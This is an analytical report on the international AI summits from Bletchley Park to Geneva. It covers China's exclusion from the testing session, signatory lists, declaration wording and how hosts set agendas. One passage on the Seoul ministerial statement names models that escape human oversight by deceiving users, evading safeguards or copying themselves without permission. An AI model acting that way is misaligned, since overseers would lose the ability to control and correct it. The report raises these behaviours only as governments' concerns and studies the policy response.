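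Neither government has said when Britain told China about the closed session, or whether China objected. It is not clear whether Wu spoke in Donelan's meeting, or whether anyone showed the Chinese a draft of the testing statement. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the statement, which could suggest that China had a choice. But Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Britain never meant to have that conversation with China.

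### What each meeting produced

The full group's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, and officials had settled most of it before anyone arrived. They circulated a draft dated 16 October and aimed to finish the wording by 25 October, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023). Clifford said he had worked a good deal with the Chinese government during the preparations. China probably exercised any influence it had over the text in those weeks, so limiting the days it could attend would have made little difference.

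At their session, ministers backed the report that Bengio was to lead, then called "State of the Science". Clifford compared it cautiously to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments. Each country at the summit would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small British secretariat would support them. The report would not contain new research or policy recommendations. Clifford thought all 28 countries, including China, could take part on equal terms because the experts came from outside government.

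Sunak's session produced the testing plan. The governments said they would build up their own ability to test AI models for dangers to national security, public safety and society, both before and after release. They also planned to exchange staff, develop shared testing methods and, when it was safe, pass on results to other countries where a company would deploy the model. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, which aimed to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024.

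Matt Warman, a former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that this agreement was "much deeper" than the rest of the summit and was all about national security. It placed more demands on participants than the declaration did, because companies would have to let outsiders examine unreleased products. But the governments promised to act only "depending on their circumstances", and Clifford told MPs that any party could withdraw the next day. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that there were few details. The section on national policy covers whether the companies kept their side of the plan.

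Leaving out China was evidently not enough to get the small group to agree on much more than that. The UK Government's summary of the summit lists more ambitious ideas that participants put off to later meetings, including turning voluntary promises into law, requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, and letting governments test models while companies were still training them. The summary does not record who proposed or resisted these ideas, but Sunak's session adopted none of them.

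### Why Britain closed the testing session

Clifford's main explanation to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was jurisdiction. He said the two industries were in "separate universes" because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western AI companies did not serve customers inside it. The testing statement is consistent with this, since under the plan to share results with countries where a company deploys its model, China would have received no results from companies that did no business there.

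Clifford's other explanation, that the countries had "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", fits the rest of the guest list much better than jurisdiction does. Eight of the ten companies were American, one was British and one was French, so seven of the eleven governments had no company of their own in the session. Those seven could still claim an interest because their citizens used the companies' products, but so did people in India and Brazil, whose governments did not attend the session.

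The jurisdiction argument also did not cover open models. When a company releases a model openly, anyone can download it and run it in another country, even if the company has no customers there. Clifford told the committee that opponents of open release regard it as irreversible proliferation. Wu had defended open release from the stage the day before. Bell pointed out that the commercial separation between China and the West might not last in any case.

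Secrecy seems a better reason for restricting later technical work than for restricting this session. Governments wanted to know whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack or carry out a large cyberattack, and a detailed answer could help an attacker. Mian told MPs that the institute was limited in what it could publish about such tests. But Sunak's session included people from rival companies and civil society, which made it a poor place to share secrets, and Britain published the outcome the same day. The sensitive terms were in separate access agreements between the British institute and individual AI companies. Clifford said the agreements covered security and intellectual property and were still being negotiated.

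A smaller group may have spoken more candidly, because the head of an AI company might well hesitate to describe a weakness in an unreleased model in front of a Chinese vice minister. Outsiders cannot check this, since Clifford declined to discuss what individuals had said in closed sessions.

Britain also had to consider its allies. Chatham House wrote that people expected Britain to align more closely with American policy on China, and that the invitation might seem to contradict Britain's own warnings about Chinese technology. Clifford said his team had been in touch with the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly, then daily, before the summit. The Americans had just restricted China's access to chips, so they would presumably have disliked discussing national security tests with a Chinese official. But Clifford did not mention any American request for the closed session when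 he explained it to MPs.

Domestic politics probably mattered too. Sunak could tell Conservative critics that China had no part in the security talks, and tell everyone else that he had included it in the summit. But if that was the main purpose of the restriction, it is surprising that ministers said almost nothing about it apart from Dowden's remark. Politics might better explain why Britain kept quiet about Wu's presence on the second day, since Truss and her allies would have disliked the news.

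Reuters suggested diplomatic protocol as another possible reason, because Wu was junior to the other participants in Sunak's session. Protocol can't have been decisive, though, because Clifford said the organisers had judged early on that the conversation would not be appropriate with China, and he did not suggest that a more senior delegate would have changed their minds.

### Objections to the arrangement

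Cui's warning about a Chinese refusal was wrong. China came, spoke at the opening and endorsed the declaration. It may have lost face over the closed session, but that did not end cooperation. British and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the time of the Paris summit, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said that China was still following the work of other countries' safety institutes. She described a Chinese research network, set up with government support, as their counterpart, in remarks published as Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). None of this shows that China was happy with its treatment in 2023.

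Britain made the slight look worse than it was. Wu was in another meeting during the official handshakes and photograph, but nobody would say so, and the press wondered why Britain had shut China out for the day. His ministry had to announce that he had attended.

The more important objection is that the testing plan left out China, which Clifford himself ranked as the world's second AI power on most measures when he listed the summit's achievements. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, argued that countries cannot solve global problems of this kind without China's support. A dangerous model built in China could harm people elsewhere, and the plan did not provide for testing it.

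Clifford replied that Chinese rules on AI were already much stricter than Western ones, though he said he was no expert. He explained that they were strict partly because a government that does not allow free speech has to control its models' output. That weakens his point, because a model that avoids forbidden political subjects can still produce good advice on making a pathogen. He was more convincing when he said that China and the West were unlikely ever to share a testing regime, because they cooperate so little on security, but that their standards might grow more alike over time.

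The gap mattered less in 2023 than it would later. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist in Chinese technology, told Henshall and Gordon that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese, although he expected Chinese companies to catch up. The plan therefore covered most of the models likely to be dangerous first. That was a reason to start without China, but not a good one for leaving it out indefinitely.

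Experts disagreed about whether China would have been a useful partner in any case. Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China, and that American diplomats found China unwilling to separate shared problems from its wider rivalry with Washington. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons while on very bad terms. The comparison supports talking to rivals, but the two countries did not begin by letting each other inspect their newest weapons. An agreement on common testing methods would be closer to what Trager had in mind than access to unreleased models.

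The closed session also probably didn't make anyone much safer from China. Truss worried about Chinese misuse of technology, but the testing plan did nothing to prevent that. American chip controls addressed it more directly. Britain published the results of the discussion within hours, so excluding Wu protected at most some frank remarks.

### If Britain had invited China to everything, or to nothing

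If China had joined Sunak's session, the testing statement would probably have been weaker, or Britain would have made the agreement somewhere else. The statement refers to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests", a phrase China could hardly have accepted alongside the United States. Given Wu's speech and Xi's new initiative, China might also have asked for a line on access to technology, which the Americans would have refused. The companies would have been wary of any wording that implied Beijing had a right to examine their models.

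The G7 was an obvious alternative venue for the testing plan. It had published its own code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, and Mian told MPs that the same British officials and ministers worked on both the G7 process and the summit. They could easily have moved the plan there and invited Singapore, South Korea and Australia as guests. If China had been admitted to every session at Bletchley Park, that might have changed where the allies met more than what they agreed.

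But Britain could have divided the subject differently. Access to unreleased models and the results of security tests were well suited to a closed group. The plans for common methods and shared standards were not especially sensitive, and ministers from all 28 countries could have discussed them in Donelan's meeting. That might have given China some part in the work on testing without giving it any secrets. It would also have helped India, Brazil and the other governments that Britain had left out of Sunak's session, even though it had none of the security concerns about them that it had about China.

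If Britain had not invited China, the testing plan would probably have been the same, since China had no part in it. The declaration would have drawn less attention, because it was notable mainly for being endorsed by both China and the United States. Chatham House had noted before the summit that several G7 leaders would be absent, and without China, the summit would have been a meeting of mostly friendly governments, much like a larger G7. The scientific report would have gone ahead, but with no experts nominated by Beijing, and Chinese officials would have had less reason to take its findings seriously.

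A true one-day invitation would have been worse than the arrangement Britain used. Wu would have missed the ministers' discussion of the scientific report, the project where Chinese participation was most useful and least risky, and Sunak's session would have been no more secure. A day limit makes sense mainly when everything on the excluded day is sensitive, or when the host cannot keep the guests apart on the same site. Neither was true at Bletchley Park. Britain closed only one session, and it could have said so in the programme and included Wu in the photograph with the other ministers.

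## Who signed what, and how much the texts say

Eleven governments backed the testing plan from Sunak's closed session at Bletchley Park, while 29, including China and the EU, backed the declaration issued the day before. That declaration was the first of five main texts governments have adopted at the summits. Seoul produced two, one from leaders and one from ministers, and Paris and New Delhi produced one each. None of the five is legally binding, so the interest lies in which governments signed them and how much the signatories agreed to do.

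The table relies on official copies of the texts. The Bletchley Park text comes from the UK Government, both Seoul texts from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris text from the copy put online by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The "strongest undertaking" is the passage closest to a promise of action, and choosing it takes some judgement.

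| Text | Endorsed by | Strongest undertaking | Deadline or follow-up | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Cooperate more closely on frontier AI risks and support an international research network | Meet again in 2024 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support AI safety institutes and encourage networks between them | Next summit in France | No specific danger, only "the broad range of risks" |
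| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks | Proposals before the Paris summit | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; more joined later | A platform for public-interest AI, launched by nine countries | Several other conferences, but not the next summit in the series | None; the one specific risk is to the integrity of information |
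| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity | None | None; the word "risk" does not appear |

### Strong language at Bletchley Park

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed on the gravest description of AI risk of any summit in the series. They said the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, either because people misused them or because the models did not act as intended. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said the dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

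Their commitments were much milder. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, but each government remained free to choose policies to suit its own circumstances. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and reduce the dangers. The firmest commitment was to meet again the next year.

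The list of names at the end of the declaration is headed "The countries represented were", so Britain treated attending and endorsing as the same thing. A government that disliked the text would have had to ask for its name to be removed from a list of attendees, which is more awkward than not signing. New Zealand, which was not on the original list, added its name on 23 October 2024.

### Two lists in Seoul

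China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, but this was not a refusal. The full title of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) attributes it to participants in the leaders' session. That session was on 21 May and the ministers' session was the next day, according to the programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The eleven governments in the leaders' declaration are the same eleven from Sunak's closed session six months earlier. India, Kenya and Indonesia did not sign it either, and nobody supposes that they refused.

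The ministers' text is a better guide to China's position, because China was there. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, reports that Chinese officials joined that day's AI safety discussions in person. But China is not among the 27 countries that signed the ministers' text. The government gives no reason in the press release, and says it looks forward to "continued engagement" with China. China may have objected to the wording, or its delegates may have lacked the authority to sign.

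Like China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new endorsers at Seoul. Ireland is very unlikely to have had a serious objection, since the EU endorsed the statement. Its ministers may have been unavailable that week. A missing name is weak evidence of disagreement unless the government has explained it.

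The two Seoul texts also differ in content. The leaders wrote about democratic values and the rule of law, welcomed one another's AI safety institutes and noted the promises companies had just made. Their annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, lists ways those institutes might work together, such as sharing information about models, tracking incidents and developing tests jointly. Most of the list comes with the words "may include" or "as appropriate", and the leaders described a future network of institutes only as a "shared ambition".

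The ministers were more specific about the dangers, describing two kinds of model that could pose severe risks. One could give meaningful help to terrorist groups or other non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving its users, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which such risks would become severe if a developer took no precautions. They wanted proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

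Britain's press release made the agreement sound firmer than it was. It announced that "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks" and that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. In the statement itself, the ministers "plan to collaborate" and have "the ambition of developing proposals", so a government that produced no proposal would not have broken its word. The statement nonetheless set the only deadline in any of the five texts for governments' work on severe risks. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

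### The American and British refusals in Paris

The American government gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, but he did not say this was why the United States had not signed.

The Trump administration was unlikely to welcome much of the statement. Its signatories wanted to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet", avoid market concentration and take account of gender equality. They also repeated their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance. Any of these might have been enough to stop the US from signing, but we can only guess which of them mattered.

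Britain said a little more. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", which does not explain what was wrong with this one. The government also complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The text supports the second complaint, since it does not discuss national security, and a footnote in the original French version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI.

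The two refusals probably had different causes. The Americans seem to have thought the statement went too far, while the British said it did not go far enough. A compromise would have been difficult in any case, because any substantial change after 6 February would presumably have meant going back to the EU's 27 governments. All of them had approved the EU's endorsement by that evening, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

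Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the statement's list of 58 countries, although all four had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They may have refused, or they may not have sent anyone with the authority to sign.

The French list was inconsistent at first. The Élysée's version has 73 entries, including Estonia twice, so it names 57 countries rather than 58. It also lists the UN, the OECD, several research institutes, a European consumer body and the AI company Hugging Face as signatories. The Canadian copy removes the second Estonia, adds Cambodia and omits every organisation except the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later reported 61 countries. The number of countries is the right figure for comparing Paris with the other summits, because no other host listed companies and charities alongside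 governments.

On safety, the Paris signatories praised the work done at Bletchley Park and in Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity but did not repeat the earlier warnings about weapons or loss of control.

The signatories were more concrete on other subjects. Nine of them, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Chile, had founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. The agency's head announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April. These undertakings have little to do with severe risks, but it is possible to check whether they were carried out.

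### The American and Chinese signatures in New Delhi

The New Delhi Declaration was due on Friday 20 February 2026 but came out late on Saturday, Fortune reported. India apparently used the extra day to collect more signatures. An earlier draft suggests that it didn't water down the text to get them.

EU officials had circulated that draft to member states on 10 February, and it is public as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It matches the final version almost word for word. Indian officials corrected a few slips in the English and replaced the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" with the names of the endorsing countries. The draft is headed as a revised version, so governments may have bargained over stronger language before 10 February, but they did not do so in the final days.

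The United States signed the declaration although Kratsios, the head of its delegation, had told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The declaration sets up no such governance. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories promise to respect national sovereignty. They do not adopt the initiatives attached to the summit, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a collection of successful AI projects, and in most cases only "take note" of them.

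In 2001 the UN General Assembly decided that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The decision applies only to UN documents, but the officials who negotiate summit declarations use the same vocabulary. The United States could therefore sign in New Delhi and keep opposing global governance without contradicting itself.

China signed too, and its small delegation probably made little difference, since officials had settled the wording more than a week earlier. The content also suited China. The New Delhi text has a section on making AI resources affordable for all countries and has favorable language on open-source applications, which fits what Wu had said at Bletchley Park, and it contains no demands on China's AI companies.

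Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its position in Paris, where Starmer's government objected to a text that was vague on governance and said too little about national security. The New Delhi Declaration is vaguer on governance and says even less about national security. Its signatories agree that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important, and they support industry-led measures. The declaration does not mention safety or frontier models. Britain may have wanted to avoid being isolated from Washington on both occasions, though it did not give that as a reason.

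### Why the New Delhi count varies

Reports of the number of endorsers in New Delhi range from 86 to 92. Most of these figures are correct for a particular date and way of counting.

On Saturday 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poorer countries. The National (2026) kept the two figures separate. Others added them together, and the headline of Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) gave the total as "88 countries".

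The three countries that joined late brought the list to 89 countries and two organisations, matching the total of 91 that IANS reported on 24 February. The Belgrade embassy's list has 89 names, two fewer than that total, because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers, Costa Rica and Guatemala. It therefore seems to date from between the two announcements. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* gives "89 countries and the EU", which matches the final number of countries but omits IFAD.

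A total of 92 does not fit any of these announcements. Another government may have joined later, or somebody may have miscounted.

About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post, so nearly 30 of them have not endorsed the declaration. It is not clear how many of those sent a government delegation. Seven countries that signed in Paris are missing from the New Delhi list, among them Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand.

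### Did wider support mean weaker content?

Governments' language on severe risks weakened as the lists of signatories grew. With 28 or 27 countries, they wrote about catastrophe, biological weapons and models that escape control. With 58 they mentioned only the integrity of information, and with 89 they mentioned no risks. A later section sets out the theory of why a text might lose content as more countries sign it, but these five texts support that idea less than the totals suggest.

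The Paris statement broadened support less than the totals suggest. Only six EU member states individually endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, alongside the EU itself, while all 27 signed in Paris and again in New Delhi. Excluding EU members, the number of countries rose from 22 at Bletchley Park to 31 in Paris and 62 in New Delhi. Most of that increase came in New Delhi, after the passages on severe risks had been dropped in Paris, where the non-EU count rose by only nine and neither the United States nor Britain signed.

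At Seoul, by contrast, the statement with more signatories was the more specific one. Leaders and ministers met on consecutive days under the same two co-chairs. The small group of leaders named no severe risk, while the larger group of ministers described two in detail. The ministers may have been readier to discuss technical matters, or the leaders may have left that work to them. However, China did not sign the ministers' statement, possibly because it was so specific.

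The clearest evidence for a trade-off comes from the American and British governments. Both refused to sign the Paris statement, then a year later signed the New Delhi one, which asked less of them. Neither government had changed in between, so this is a fairer comparison than one between Seoul and New Delhi. However, Britain had complained that the Paris text was too weak, and both governments may have had reasons to please India that were unrelated to the wording.

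The Paris statement also shows how a few countries can commit to more than the rest within a widely backed text. All 58 countries backed the statement, but only nine of them created the platform for public-interest AI. The other 49 could approve of the platform without taking on any duties.

Too much else changed between the summits to isolate the effect of the number of signatories. Each summit had a different main host, which chose its own subjects. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, so the two countries that had done most to start the series came to Paris with new leaders. France may have left out severe risks because it wanted to talk about jobs and energy, not because some government objected to them. In that case, the statement would have been much the same with fewer signatories.

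Successive drafts would be better evidence than finished texts. If an early version contained a passage on biological weapons that was removed after a particular government complained, that would show what was given up for its signature. The New Delhi draft covers only the last days of the negotiation. It shows that India did not trade away content at the end, but Indian officials could still have written a mild text from the beginning because they wanted everyone to sign.

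The signatures are also a poor guide to how governments behave. Eighteen countries and the EU endorsed all four of the widely supported texts: Bletchley, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Paris and New Delhi. The United States, which did not endorse the Paris text, and China, which did not endorse the Seoul one, have most of the companies that build frontier models. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. Of those two, only the Bletchley Declaration, from 2023, acknowledges that AI could cause a catastrophe.

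## Who sets the agenda

Each host chooses the subjects of its summit, so France could leave severe risks out of the Paris statement without overruling anyone. Hosts make most of these choices in the months before the summit, which makes them hard to reverse by the time the guests arrive.

### How a host steers a summit

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and its chair's summary referred to "forthcoming AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France. Both countries dropped "safety" from the title. France replaced it with "action", and India used "impact". A summit's title probably affects which officials a government sends and what they prepare to discuss, though it isn't binding.

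Britain narrowed the subject further in the five objectives it published on 4 September 2023, two months before the summit. Four concerned the risks of frontier AI and what to do about them, and only the last was about benefits. None covered military uses of AI. The chair's summary mentions these briefly, as a risk that was not the main subject on either day, and refers readers to a separate summit on military AI.

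Background papers let the host describe the problem before anyone else does. On 25 October Britain published a discussion paper on what frontier AI could do and how it might cause harm. Two days later it published a guide to safety practices for developers, and seven companies released their own safety policies. Delegates could disagree with these documents, but few governments would have had time to write an alternative in the week left before the summit.

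The order of sessions matters too. At Bletchley Park, the roundtables on risks, including misuse and loss of control, came before those on what governments and companies should do. If the day had begun with poorer countries' lack of computing power, the same delegates might have drawn up a different list of tasks.

The host also writes the first draft of the declaration. The host's subjects stay in unless someone objects, while a guest who wants to add one has to persuade everybody else. Britain was circulating a draft two weeks before its summit, and India's text hardly changed in the ten days before its own.

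A host has less control over its speakers. Narendra Modi opened the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and announced that India would host the next one, which suited both countries. JD Vance promised at the same summit that his government would do everything it could to defend American leadership in AI. His speech provoked reactions around the world, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of cabinet papers from the Swiss departments responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA).

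After a summit, the host writes the record. Britain said openly that the themes in its summary included some of its own priorities, "beyond its role as Chair".

### From five objectives to two priorities

| Summit | Subjects the host chose | Where severe risks fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Understanding frontier risks, international cooperation, safety measures by developers, joint research, AI for good | In four of the five objectives |
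| Seoul | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Under safety |
| Paris | Public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, global governance | Mainly under trust |
| New Delhi | Human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and efficiency, science, access to AI resources, economic growth and social good | Under safe and trusted AI |
| Geneva | AI as a driver of prosperity and progress, trustworthy and responsible AI | Under trustworthy AI, if at all |

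The Seoul and Paris summits both widened the agenda. Velasco and colleagues describe Seoul as a summit on advanced AI that covered its opportunities as well as its dangers. In their view, Paris also added subjects that are not specific to the most capable systems. An ordinary chatbot can affect jobs or spread false information, so a meeting on those subjects can go well without any discussion of the most capable systems.

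India's organisers called their seven themes "chakras" and grouped them under people, planet and progress. The safety theme, "safe and trusted", was broad enough to cover both a biased loan decision and a model that escapes human control. Severe risks therefore fell within the agenda, but the Indian government could cover the theme without discussing them.

### Geneva's priorities and money

The Swiss Federal Council chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the motto for 2027 and announced two priorities on 12 August 2026, which its English press release gives as AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". In French, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the second priority covers the conditions for reliable and responsible development as well as use. This may just be loose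 translation, but the difference matters for severe risks because a summit limited to the use of AI could leave out how companies train and test their models.

UVEK and EDA were unusually frank in their papers about why a government would want to host a summit. In June 2025 the two Swiss departments listed five aims: to display Swiss excellence in AI, build bridges between rival powers, strengthen Geneva as a home for international organisations, use AI to support international law, and encourage Swiss companies to use AI. Reducing severe risks was not one of the five, although the departments expected growing demand for global rules to control risks.

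UVEK and EDA also explained the decision to invite ministers rather than heads of state. Geneva can host a ministerial conference without special arrangements, while heads of state would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. The departments accepted that leaders bring publicity, since the Bletchley Park and Paris summits had attracted far more than Seoul, but they thought Switzerland would gain less from it than a large country with a powerful president.

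In those papers the departments planned for about 5 million francs, and the official estimate has since risen to 6 million. The departments put Britain's spending at around 43 million, and France's at 13 million euros excluding security in one paper and about 11 million francs in another. In September 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, was still confident of success, although Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) called the budget rather small.

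Switzerland needs sponsors because the summit's budget is small. About 2 million of the original 5 million francs had no source, and the departments warned that Switzerland could not hold the summit without the money. They later collected pledges worth 2.5 million francs from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups, all of which had to have a sufficient connection with Switzerland. The rule that keeps sponsors away from the official agenda does not mention side events. The departments expected other organisations to provide these, because the budget would cover only the core summit. A sponsor who wanted to promote a subject would presumably do so at a side event.

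Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate, has spent her career in physics and not in AI policy, so it is hard to tell from her appointment which subjects the Geneva summit will favour. Rösti's views are clearer. He welcomes international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). He also wants the summit to discuss how everyone, including developing countries, can take part in AI, La Télé reported.

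*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) describes growing pressure on Rösti from members of parliament. The motions that the government is ready to accept would base minimum standards on what models can do and the effects they could have. They would also require the government to support an international network for independent testing, according to Cash. The government has not explained why it accepts them. It opposes a motion from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat who wants work on a binding agreement to start in Geneva, though Inside IT reported that the government shares part of her concern.

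Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* in late November that the Swiss government had become keen on minimum standards after some initial hesitation and was speaking more ambitiously at events. He supports the motions for such standards, so he has an obvious interest in saying this. The government's published priorities have not changed since August, and a motion binds it only if both chambers of parliament pass it.

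### A loss of focus or a correction?

The change from safety to action to impact looks like a loss of focus to anyone who thinks the summits exist to deal with the most capable AI systems. Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that a wider scope could draw attention away from the few companies that build such systems and entangle the talks in older arguments, such as how to regulate social media. They also doubted that all the new subjects needed coordination at this level. For example, a government can retrain its own workers without an international agreement, but it can't easily test a foreign company's unreleased model.

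Others can reasonably see the move to a broader agenda as a correction. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so a summit on testing such models gives their ministers little to do. Many participants at the Bletchley Park summit already wanted governments to treat present harms, such as discrimination and false stories about election candidates, as urgently as future ones. Others there said that developing countries would feel the effects of AI without having the technology to build it.

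This explains what later hosts added better than it explains what they removed. The ministers in Seoul also had innovation and inclusivity on their programme, but they still wrote the most detailed passage on severe risks of any summit in the series. Participants at Bletchley Park had already said that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on existing ones.

Paris is also a poor example of a correction. UVEK and EDA wrote that industrialised countries had dominated it, like the earlier summits, and that few representatives of the global South attended apart from India's. That seems harsh, since participants came from over 100 countries. But the departments also wrote that leading participants had tried to outbid one another with investment promises in the hundreds of billions, which can hardly have been what poorer countries were asking for. They thought France had wanted, among other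 things, to present itself as a centre of innovation. New Delhi is a much better example of a correction, since its topics included access to computing power and many more developing countries endorsed the result.

National interest therefore explains at least part of the change. A president who wants to attract investors has little reason to open the summit with a session on catastrophic risks, whatever most other countries would prefer.

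### What Bletchley Park left for later

The chair's summary from Bletchley Park lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants raised but did not adopt. According to the UK Government, participants agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France. The list therefore offers a way to check whether topics stay on the agenda when the host changes. The right-hand column draws on the later declarations and the company pledges from Seoul.

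| Policy raised at Bletchley Park | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Put voluntary commitments into law, and agree measurable international safety standards | More voluntary commitments in Seoul; no later declaration promised laws |
| Presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, perhaps above a set level of capability | Partly taken up in Seoul, where ministers planned risk thresholds and companies promised to hold back models that exceeded their own limits |
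| Let governments test models early in training, and develop ways to forecast what a model will be able to do | In Seoul, companies promised to assess risks during training themselves, where appropriate |
| Set standards for how often a model may fail or surprise its users | No undertaking |
| Test AI where people actually use it, with an infallible off-switch in critical infrastructure | No undertaking |
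| Weigh the dangers of open models against their benefits | The New Delhi text favours open-source applications |
| Reduce the risk of interference in elections | Paris signatories promised to keep addressing risks to information |
| Make sure AI benefits as many people as possible and shields them from harm | Prominent in Paris and New Delhi |

The subjects that survived best from one summit to the next required little of AI developers. Equity was on the list from the beginning, so when the Paris and New Delhi summits took it up, they followed up part of what Bletchley Park had left unfinished. The five policies at the top of the table would have placed duties on developers or given governments new powers over them. Apart from the partial steps in Seoul, later summits did not pursue these policies.

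The agreement to return to the list was weak from the start because Britain alone issued the document containing it. Neither South Korea nor France had signed a promise to put the eight policies on its programme.

### Four ways to set an agenda

Velasco and colleagues compare four models for setting the agenda. The eight deferred policies offer a limited test of these models, because governments can discuss a policy at every summit and never adopt it.

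Under the *host-led* model, which the series uses now, the host sets the agenda. Part of the earlier agenda survived for six months, through the Seoul summit, which was a favourable case because Britain helped to organise it and the guest list hardly changed. France had no such tie to the earlier agenda and dropped most of it. The model's advantage is that a host that can show off its own industry has a good reason to spend money and political effort on the event. Leaders came to Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but the host's freedom also allowed Switzerland to do without leaders.

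*Multiple workstreams* are parallel groups of experts, businesses or civil society organisations that write their own agendas and send recommendations to the main summit. The G20 works this way, and France used something similar. A permanent group on testing could have kept working on failure rates and off-switches while the leaders talked about jobs. But it could not have made the leaders read its findings, and the French groups did not bring the stricter Bletchley proposals into the Paris statement. The host would lose little prestige under this model because it would still run the main summit, and leaders would have just as much reason to attend. The groups need staff and money, which would be a problem for a host with Switzerland's budget.

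Under *coordinated succession*, three consecutive hosts agree on a shared plan, and each chooses the details of its own summit. The model comes from the European Union, where three consecutive holders of the Council presidency write an 18-month programme together. If Britain, South Korea and France had done this in late 2023, the deferred policies would probably at least have been on the agenda in Paris. France might still have insisted on vaguer wording before it agreed.

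The protection would not have lasted long, because Britain would have left the group after Paris. The 18-month period also suits the EU, whose presidencies last six months, better than it suits the summits today. Paris came 15 months after Bletchley Park, but Geneva will come 28 months after Paris. A plan for three summits would now have to last through several generations of AI models and probably some changes of government.

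A fixed programme would be a moderate disadvantage for the host. A new president would inherit subjects that somebody else had chosen, but could still add others. Leaders might be slightly less keen to attend, although a few would value knowing in advance what they would have to decide.

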